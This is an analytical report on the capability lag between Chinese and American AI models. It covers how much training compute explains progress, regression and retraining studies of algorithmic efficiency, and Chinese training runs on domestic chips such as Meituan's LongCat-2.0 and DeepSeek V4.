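High token use doesn't account for all of China's progress, however. CAISI limited the tokens for each agentic task when it tested V4, so its estimate of an eight-month lag already reflects those limits. Chinese models can also be cheap to use despite their long answers. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare costs. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. These figures use the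 prices developers charge, which may not reflect their computing costs.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

On the ECI, Chinese models fell further behind American models during 2025, then narrowed the gap in mid-2026. The table shows how Chinese models that set national records compare with Epoch AI's trend line for the American frontier.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | Trend line reached that score | Lag at release (months) |
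|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | November 2024 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | January 2025 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | March 2025 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | April 2025 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | June 2025 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | August 2025 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | November 2025 | 6.4 |
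| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | February 2026 | 5.1 |

These lags are the smallest for each period, because the lag grows every day until the follower's next release. The increase in the lag from DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K2.6 is larger than the uncertainty in the two scores. Uncertainty could explain the decrease from K2.6 to K3, because their 90 per cent intervals overlap (about 6.3 to 9.0 months for K2.6 and 3.1 to 7.3 months for K3). The lag seems to have fluctuated around six months since late 2025, with no clear trend.

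Other measurements suggest that the gap has narrowed. The UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap has narrowed fastest on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives heavy weight to coding and agentic tasks.

A shorter lag in months can also mean a larger gap in ability when models improve faster. thezvi put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and remarked that the months are "denser now". Epoch AI's growth rates support this. Before reasoning models, the frontier gained 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag equaled 3.5 points. It has since gained 14 points a year, so a five-month lag equals 5.8 points.

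The newest Chinese result comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on 23 October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports a score of 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and below only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Anthropic had released the previous Opus model on 24 July, so by this measure the lag was less than three months. Moonshot achieved this score without a new pre-training run. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the model as a version of K3 with further post-training. The gains were largest in tasks involving repeated coding, tool use and debugging, the skills that count most on this index.

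By 4 December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on Artificial Analysis's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The difference had been 3 points in October. Newer American models could explain the increase, and so could changes to the index, which Artificial Analysis revises from time to time. EconoTimes also reports that K3.1 Pro matched an earlier closed American model on another measure, the Progress Index, with a lag of 93 days, which is close to the October result.

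In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and American action against distillation. No measurement from late 2026 yet shows a lag that long. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that current lags reflect both what Chinese developers can do alone and what they gain from American models and smuggled chips. If so, the lag could grow without any change in China's own abilities.

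Developers with better access to chips are sometimes much further behind. The French company Mistral can buy Nvidia's best chips, but its Medium 3.5 model of April 2026 was 15 months behind the American frontier on Epoch AI's trend line. Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 Ultra, released that June, was 16 months behind. The two companies may not have been aiming for the frontier with these models, but access to good chips evidently did not put them ahead of Moonshot or DeepSeek.

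## Statistical and experimental studies of how much compute explains

In early 2025, DeepSeek and xAI released models four weeks apart with almost the same ECI score, although xAI used about 88 times as much training compute. Yet over several years, scores and compute have risen together. Regressions on hundreds of models, and experiments that retrain small models with outdated methods, help explain how both can be true.

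### Similar scores, very different compute

These figures come from Epoch AI's data of December 2025, so a few scores differ by about half a point from its later ones.

| Model | Developer | Release | Compute (FLOP) | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 | 136.9–141.2 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 | 135.4–140.1 |
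| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 5 April 2025 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 129.8 | 123.7–131.8 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | 145.1–149.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | 25 July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 | 141.9–148.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5 August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 | 135.2–143.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | fixed |

Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B Thinking came out 16 days apart. Grok 4 used about 100 times as much compute and scored two points higher. Their score intervals overlap, as do those of Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1, so either model in each pair could be the better one.

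The compute ratios are uncertain too. Epoch AI labels its estimate for R1 "Confident", those for Grok 3 and Qwen3 "Likely" and that for Grok 4 "Speculative". If the errors are independent, the ratio between Grok 3 and R1 has a 90 per cent range of about 7 to 1,100, and the ratio between Grok 4 and Qwen3 has a range of 1.6 to 6,600. These ranges are probably too wide, and even a ratio of 7 would be a large difference in compute between two models with the same score.

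Reasoning training can't explain all such cases. GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 both lack it, and they scored 137.2 and 136.5 on compute that differed 112-fold. (Epoch AI gives V3 one score for both its original version and its update of March 2025.)

Scores also vary widely among models trained with similar compute. Llama 4 Scout, R1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B Thinking each used between 4.0 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and came out within seven months of each other, yet their scores range from 130 to 145. The American frontier takes about a year to gain 15 points. Neither Scout nor gpt-oss-120b was its developer's strongest model, but Meta and OpenAI had far better access to chips than DeepSeek or Alibaba.

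Someone comparing two models can easily pick a pair that supports a particular conclusion. xAI's models used exceptional amounts of compute, so any rival looks efficient by comparison. GPT-5 used 14 times as much compute as Qwen3-235B Thinking, came out two weeks later and scored nearly five points higher, which fits the view that more compute produces more capability. Researchers need data on many models to find out which pairs are typical.

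### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gathered compute estimates and test scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The test was MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute that such models use while answering. They then fitted the equation

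ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is the training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to lift a model from 50 to 69 per cent. The period term covers improvements in method that all developers share. The developer term covers a company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title, and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model.

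Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores, the developer 14 per cent and shared progress about 7 per cent. The other 47 per cent is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45 per cent.

Compute looks much more important at the frontier. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, scored 30 per cent, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last period, scored 85. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of Llama 2's performance to compute and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's. These shares depend on the baseline, so the change between the two models is easier to interpret. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company advantages 0.3. The remainder was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 was relative to Meta's.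 They conclude from this breakdown that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

The result depends on some doubtful compute figures. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used rough estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which put it at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's estimate. With Epoch AI's number and the same slope, compute still contributes 2.1 of the 2.5 rise. But the slope is also uncertain. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation only to the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute added just 0.47. With that slope and Epoch AI's number, compute contributes only about half of the rise.

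Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. V3 scored 73 per cent, an increase in log-odds of 1.8 over Llama 2, and they attribute 1.5 of this to compute. But they count V3 at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times Epoch AI's figure, apparently because they used its total parameters instead of its active ones. V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2, so with the same slope, compute explains 0.5 of the 1.8.

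The regression also ranks DeepSeek as the least efficient of the major developers, at 2.3 times the efficiency of small developers, compared with 60 times for Microsoft. The same mistake probably explains this odd result. The paper's evidence that compute drives the frontier is therefore reasonably good for the American models but poor for the Chinese one.

The paper finds a wide spread in efficiency among models from the same developer. After allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile performs as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times the compute. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the spread is 186-fold. These factors are so large partly because scores respond weakly to compute. A 41-fold difference in efficiency is the difference between scoring 50 per cent and 78 per cent. For the same reason, any noise in the test or error in a compute estimate becomes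 a large apparent difference in efficiency.

About 770 of the models are versions of 211 base models, which users and companies fine-tuned for different purposes. Mertens and colleagues gave each version its base model's training data count, so the compute figures can't explain why one version of a base model outperforms another. This inflates the share of variation that seems specific to individual models.

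### Growth over years and differences within a year

Compute can explain most of the growth in capability over several years and still be a poor predictor of which of two current models is better. Similarly, age explains most of the difference in height between toddlers and teenagers but almost none of the difference within one school class, because the children are all about the same age.

Frontier training compute grew several hundredfold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 by Epoch AI's estimates, and 5,000-fold by those of Mertens and colleagues. Either increase outweighs even a 41-fold difference in efficiency. Two leading models from the same year usually differ much less in compute, so efficiency can easily determine which one scores higher.

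The regression can be used to estimate roughly how often a model with more compute will score higher than one with less. If one developer trains both models in the same period, and model-specific differences follow a bell curve with the 41-fold spread, a model with twice the compute of the other will score higher about 63 per cent of the time, and one with ten times the compute about 87 per cent of the time. The odds are closer to even if the models come from different companies, because company differences add to the spread.

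The slope may also include the effects of other things that money buys. A company that can afford 100,000 chips can usually also afford the best researchers, more experiments and better data. The developer term removes these effects only if a company's advantage stays constant, but the leading companies grew richer and hired heavily during the period. If a government suddenly took away half of such a company's chips, the company would still have its researchers and methods, so its models' performance would probably fall less than the regression predicts. The loss could grow over time, because researchers also need chips to test new ideas.

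### How fast methods improve

Ho and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing models within a family. A developer trains the models in a family with the same methods and data, so differences between them come mainly from compute. Using the capability scale they had built from many benchmarks, they fitted

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and then measured how fast b rose among the best models of all developers.

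The average k is 0.168. On the ECI, this means that ten times the compute adds about 9 points, with values from 7 to 11 across the three families. At 9 points per tenfold increase, Grok 3 should have beaten DeepSeek-R1 by 18 points, but they tied. One ECI point corresponds to about 1.3 times the compute, so an ordinary uncertainty of a few points in a model's score makes a big difference to its estimated efficiency.

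Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is sensitive to k because k is in the exponent. Using the Llama 2 family to estimate k gives a 4-fold reduction a year, while the Llama 3.1 family gives 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1-fold to 50-fold. When they estimated k from all models instead of from families, the rate fell to 2.7-fold. They expected that method to underestimate the rate, because newer models have both more compute and better methods, and a simple slope attributes the whole improvement to compute.

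More direct methods of estimating efficiency gains are less reliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly, using about a fifth of the compute by Ho and colleagues' figures. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 200 million-fold in a year.

On these estimates, better methods account for just over half of recent progress at the frontier. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year, of which 0.30 would have come without any growth in compute. Mertens and colleagues found a much smaller role for methods, partly because of their high figure for GPT-4.5 and partly because they excluded reasoning models, which Ho and colleagues included. Those models brought a large jump in capability with little growth in training compute.

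For several years the standard estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper led by Ho. It covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, from a 2024 study. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now estimates about 10-fold a year, including improvements in post-training, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

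| Source | Basis | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.8–6.3 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Prices for using open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers on MMLU-Pro | 3.4 | none given |
| Ho and colleagues | Many benchmarks, slope from Llama families | 6 | 1–50 |
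| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |

Mertens and colleagues report a 7.5-fold gain between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart, which works out to 3.4-fold a year. The whole gain came before mid-2024, with no further shared progress between the second and third periods. With the flatter slope for large models, the annual rate would be about 11-fold.

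The 2024 paper also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, pointed out that this is false and could bias the result in either direction. Ho concedes that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a result of compute spending. Compute and capability both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so it is hard to tell from trends over time how much methods would have improved without more chips.

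### Retraining models with old methods

Experiments can separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, because the researcher chooses both. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with old and new methods and measured how much more compute the old methods needed to reach the same loss. They wanted to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 paper had found for 2012 to 2023.

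The researchers began with a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one part at a time with an older version. The parts included the way the model marks word order, the rescaling of numbers between layers, and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters). Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from adopting the transformer, gives 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

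Next they tested whether the gains grow with compute by training transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The LSTM is the older design that transformers replaced. It reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token in the passage.

Some loss is unavoidable, because no model can predict text perfectly. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted this part and fitted a curve to the rest:

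remaining loss = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Increasing compute tenfold therefore removes 19 per cent of the remaining loss for the transformer and 14 per cent for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage widens as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

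A transformer with several parts replaced by older versions had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. Most later refinements therefore save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

The other large change is in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. The two rules give similar results for small runs but diverge for large ones, because the older rule trains large models on far too little text.

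Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, they estimate

- a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- a 3.7-fold gain from Chinchilla scaling
- a 2.6-fold gain from everything else, of which mixture-of-experts contributes 2-fold

These changes multiply to a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same changes would give a gain of only about 20-fold. Most of the gain appears only at large compute because the two biggest changes help more as compute grows.

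The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline. If nobody had invented anything after the transformer and developers had only trained larger ones, each new model would still look more efficient than the last when compared with an LSTM of the same performance. An observer using that comparison would record steady algorithmic progress, even though there would be none relative to earlier transformers. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that mixture-of-experts models improve by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

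The experiments were very small, taking three days on eight older Nvidia chips. The LSTM runs stayed below about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the headline result extrapolates the curve by five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total gain would be between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. A less favourable way of varying the curve widens the range to between 17-fold and 2.16 million-fold. The finding that transformers gain more from scale is much better supported than the figure of 3,360.

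Loss on ordinary text is also a narrow measure, and Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data, which may matter more than model design. Ho points out that a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released six years earlier, and that their designs don't look different enough to explain this. He thinks better data explains most of that gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea by combining model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared the models on relatively easy tests instead of on loss. They found that data accounted for most of the progress.

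### Whether developers with less compute gain less

A new method that saves the same proportion of compute at every scale helps a developer with few chips as much as one with many, but a method whose savings grow with scale puts the developer with few chips further behind. The curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues imply that a developer with a twentieth of its rival's compute would get only about a third of the efficiency gain from switching to transformers. The switch also increases the effect of a 20-fold compute advantage, which removes 24 per cent of the remaining loss with transformers, compared with 18 per cent with LSTMs.

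The benefit of Chinchilla scaling also grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a benefit of about 30-fold for a run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of many Chinese runs, and about 280-fold for a run the size of Grok 4. Both figures are relative to a scaling rule that developers abandoned years ago, so they are weak evidence of any current advantage.

Using figures from an earlier version of the same experiments, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that a developer held at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP would have doubled its efficiency every 13 months between 2017 and 2025, instead of every 7 months with growing compute. It also cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts models grows with scale, one estimating a 7-fold benefit at 10²² FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰. The size of the effect is unclear because these estimates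 disagree, but a benefit that grows with scale would strengthen the case that compute and algorithmic progress are linked.

Chinese models are a good test of how much compute explains, because compute in the best-documented Chinese runs grew little between mid-2024 and late 2025. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, used 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and has an ECI of 125.3. Its Qwen3-235B Thinking, released 413 days later, used 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and has an ECI of 145.3. Two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, were also released 413 days apart and differ by 20 points.

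| | Alibaba's models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the earlier model (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute of the later model (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Gain in ECI | 20 points | 20 points |
| Points explained by more compute | 2 | 4 |
| Implied gain in efficiency | about 90-fold | about 60-fold |

The last two rows use the average slope of 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. The difference between 90-fold and 60-fold means little, since Qwen2's score alone has an interval ten points wide and both American compute estimates are speculative. But Alibaba's efficiency improved at least as fast as the American leaders' did, with about a tenth of their compute. If that year's improvements had depended on scale as strongly as the switch to transformers did, Alibaba's gain should have been only a third to a half of theirs.

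One reason may be that Alibaba's runs were large by the standard of the experiments. Even 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is more than 200 times the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves. Chinese developers also adopted transformers and Chinchilla scaling long ago, so they already had the benefit of both without having had to discover them. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A follower can skip much of that work by reading the published result, but not when American companies keep their methods secret.

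Alibaba's 90-fold gain in 413 days is about 54-fold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches a similar number by tracking the least compute any model has needed to match a capability level that others had already reached. This is the progress of followers, who can copy, and it can be much faster than progress at the frontier. The estimate is fragile because its starting points include xAI's Grok models, whose unusually high compute makes later models look more efficient. In the discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, the author acknowledges this problem and the lack of compute data for many closed models, but replies that the rate is still 16- to 26-fold a year at several levels without such models.

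Much of the Chinese gain probably came from the one-time introduction of reasoning training, which Qwen2-72B predates. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training is equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Without that tenfold increase, Alibaba's efficiency gain falls to about 7-fold a year, close to the 6-fold that Ho and colleagues found for the frontier. Some of the remaining gain may come from learning from American models' outputs, which the compute figures don't include.

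Chinese progress over the next year relied more on compute. Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, used 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored about the same as Qwen3-235B Thinking, from July. Kimi K3, from July 2026, scored 12.5 points higher than Qwen3-235B Thinking on Epoch AI's later data, and used about five times as much compute by Cunningham's estimate. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, the extra compute accounts for about half of that improvement.

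## Training programmes as test cases

Training programmes at individual companies test whether a developer needs strong chips to build a strong model, and whether having them is enough. The Chinese company Meituan trained a very large model entirely on Chinese chips, while xAI, Mistral and Amazon have access to the best American chips and still trail the leading developers.

### LongCat-2.0

Meituan, best known for delivering meals, released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token. According to *LongCat-2.0*, Meituan's page accompanying the model's weights, the company trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports that Meituan trained the model from scratch on 50,000 Chinese chips. Less than two weeks earlier,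 *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) had said that no developer was known to have pre-trained a top Chinese model on domestic chips.

The usual rule gives the training compute:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3 and about half that of GPT-4. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days, assuming chips similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B. The 910B is usually rated at about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit FLOP per second. At 30 per cent utilisation, 50,000 of them perform 4.8 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second and would finish in 24 days without interruptions. Cunningham assumes that failures and restarts leave the cluster making progress 40 to 75 per cent of the time. The run would then take between 32 and 60 days, so 33 days is close to the best case.

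Two of Meituan's statements can be roughly checked against each other. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, gives a steady throughput of more than a trillion tokens a day, so 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days. Meituan also writes of "millions of accelerator-days", and even two million would mean 40 days on 50,000 chips. The figures are roughly consistent, but they all come from Meituan.

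Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took, what utilisation it achieved, how often chips failed or how much time it lost to restarts. It reports that it cut the daily failure rate by more than 70 per cent and raised utilisation 1.5-fold, but gives no baseline for either. It also reports that it never had to return to an earlier saved state.

It is also uncertain which chip Meituan used. Cunningham infers the 910B because Meituan said its chips had less memory than the 80 GB of an Nvidia H800, while the newer 910C has 128 GB. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that others infer the 910C. Meituan's description might also fit the 910C if the company counted dies instead of chips, since each 910C contains two 64 GB dies. Meituan linked its machines in groups of up to 48, and 48 machines with eight 910Cs each would have 384 chips, the same number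 as Huawei's CloudMatrix system. If Meituan was counting dies, its "50,000 chips" would be 25,000 Ascend 910Cs.

Because the chips had small memories, Meituan had to divide the work in six ways, for example by splitting up the experts, the training data and the long passages of text. It also gave the model a table of 135 billion parameters for common sequences of tokens. Looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic, so the table adds parameters without much extra work for slow chips. Meituan says the way it connected the machines raised training throughput by about 30 per cent.

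Meituan's runs have also grown quickly. Its LongCat-Flash model of September 2025 had about 27 billion active parameters. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) says Meituan trained it on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days. That took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so LongCat-2.0 used about three times as much ten months later.

### Equal compute, unequal models

LongCat-2.0 is a capable model but not a leading one. In Meituan's own comparison, it scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing software, slightly above the 58.6 reported for GPT-5.5 but well below the 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. It scored 88.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, behind both. Outside tests are less favourable, placing LongCat-2.0 near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Cunningham. Nemotron was 16 months behind the American frontier on Epoch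 AI's trend line, so LongCat-2.0 was probably more than a year behind.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro makes the obvious explanation, weak chips, less convincing. The figures in the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), show that the two models are almost the same size and used almost the same amount of compute.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | LongCat-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | April 2026 | June 2026 |
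| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 49 billion | about 48 billion |
| Training tokens | 33 trillion | 35 trillion |
| Pre-training compute (FLOP) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips used for pre-training | undisclosed | Chinese |
| Similar model in outside tests | GPT-5 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |

V4 was about nine months behind the American frontier when it was released. If LongCat-2.0 was about as far behind as Nemotron, DeepSeek got several months' more capability from the same number of operations. An operation counts the same on any chip, so most of the difference must come from data, methods and post-training. The chips could still have had an indirect effect, because engineers who spend months getting a cluster to work have less time to improve the model. The two companies also had different aims, since DeepSeek is an AI laboratory and Meituan builds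 models mainly for its own business.

Meituan's next model did better in the company's own tests. *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* (秦, 2026) reports that Meituan also trained LongCat-2.5, released on 2 November, entirely on domestic chips, and that it scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on several benchmarks. Anthropic had released those two models about five and three months earlier. Developers' own tests tend to overstate their models' performance, as DeepSeek's did for V4, so the true lag is probably longer than these dates suggest. *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (智东西, 2026) notes that LongCat-2.5 was still behind Opus 5 on command-line tasks.

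Other Chinese developers have trained models on domestic chips. The state newspaper Global Times reports that China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*). ByteDance has confirmed that it pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips.

### Which chips trained DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek V4 is a stronger model than LongCat-2.0, so it would be better evidence against the first belief if DeepSeek had trained it on Huawei chips. Most of the evidence suggests that DeepSeek used them for only part of the training.

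DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes, Pro and the smaller Flash. On the day of the release, Baptista reported for Reuters that Huawei said its chips had done part of Flash's training. DeepSeek did not say whether it had used Nvidia chips, which it had used for V3 and R1. In its technical report, DeepSeek says it tested one technique, which lets the model's experts exchange data while they compute, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Quartz (2026) noted that it was unknown how the training was divided between the two companies' chips.

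Flash has 13 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Huawei's chips contributed only to Flash, they did at most a fifth of the pre-training computation for the two models.

According to a Reuters report carried by Firstpost, a senior Trump administration official alleged that DeepSeek had trained its latest model in mainland China on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are banned there, and might claim to have used Huawei's. Reuters could not establish how the official got this information. AFP cited other reports that smugglers had taken apart Blackwell systems in third countries and shipped them to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling "seems farfetched". The administration and Nvidia both have an interest in the answer, and neither has published evidence that would settle the question.

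DeepSeek probably did not pre-train V4 on the Ascend 950, because pre-training had to be complete before April 2026 and the company expected large numbers of 950 systems only in the second half of the year. The older 910C was available, and on Cunningham's more favourable assumptions, 16,000 of them could have pre-trained V4 Pro in about 41 days. But DeepSeek trains its models with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C does not support directly. The Financial Times also reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia for training.

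Most likely, DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips and used Huawei chips for some of the later stages. It certainly uses Huawei chips to serve customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on them.

### Post-training V4 on 1,000 Ascend chips

In June 2026, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that researchers from Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other research institutions in Shenzhen had post-trained DeepSeek's V4 Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. They adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters of the model, which DeepSeek had already trained. DeepSeek was not part of the team, so the project is not evidence about DeepSeek's own training.

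The institute's paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), explains why this was difficult. With the publicly available software, utilisation was only 11.67 per cent, and communication between chips took up about half of the running time. V4's attention mechanism saves work on long texts by selecting a small part of the earlier text for each token. The chips also spent much of their time finding and moving these pieces while their arithmetic units sat idle.

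The researchers divided the model differently among the chips, moved some of the coordination work to ordinary processors and rewrote the slowest programs. Utilisation rose 2.9-fold on the same chips, to 34.22 per cent, which is about what DeepSeek had achieved in pre-training V3 on Nvidia chips. Much of Huawei's disadvantage in training could therefore come from immature software, which engineers can fix much faster than they can build a chip factory.

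However, the project was far from a full training run. The team specialised V4 in operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes, and raised its average score on four tests in the field from 70 to 77 per cent. A cluster of 1,000 chips also avoids many of the failures and delays that affect a cluster of 50,000.

### A run the size of Kimi K3

Cunningham's estimate that a run the size of Kimi K3, at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs follows from a few inputs:

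50,000 chips × 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 30% utilisation × 75% of the time ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

The speed is half the chip's 8-bit peak, as is usual for 16-bit numbers. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut the time by up to half, but it would speed up Nvidia's chips by about as much, so the comparison with five days on 50,000 GB300s would barely change. The run would take 90 days on 27,000 of Huawei's chips and 30 days on 81,000.

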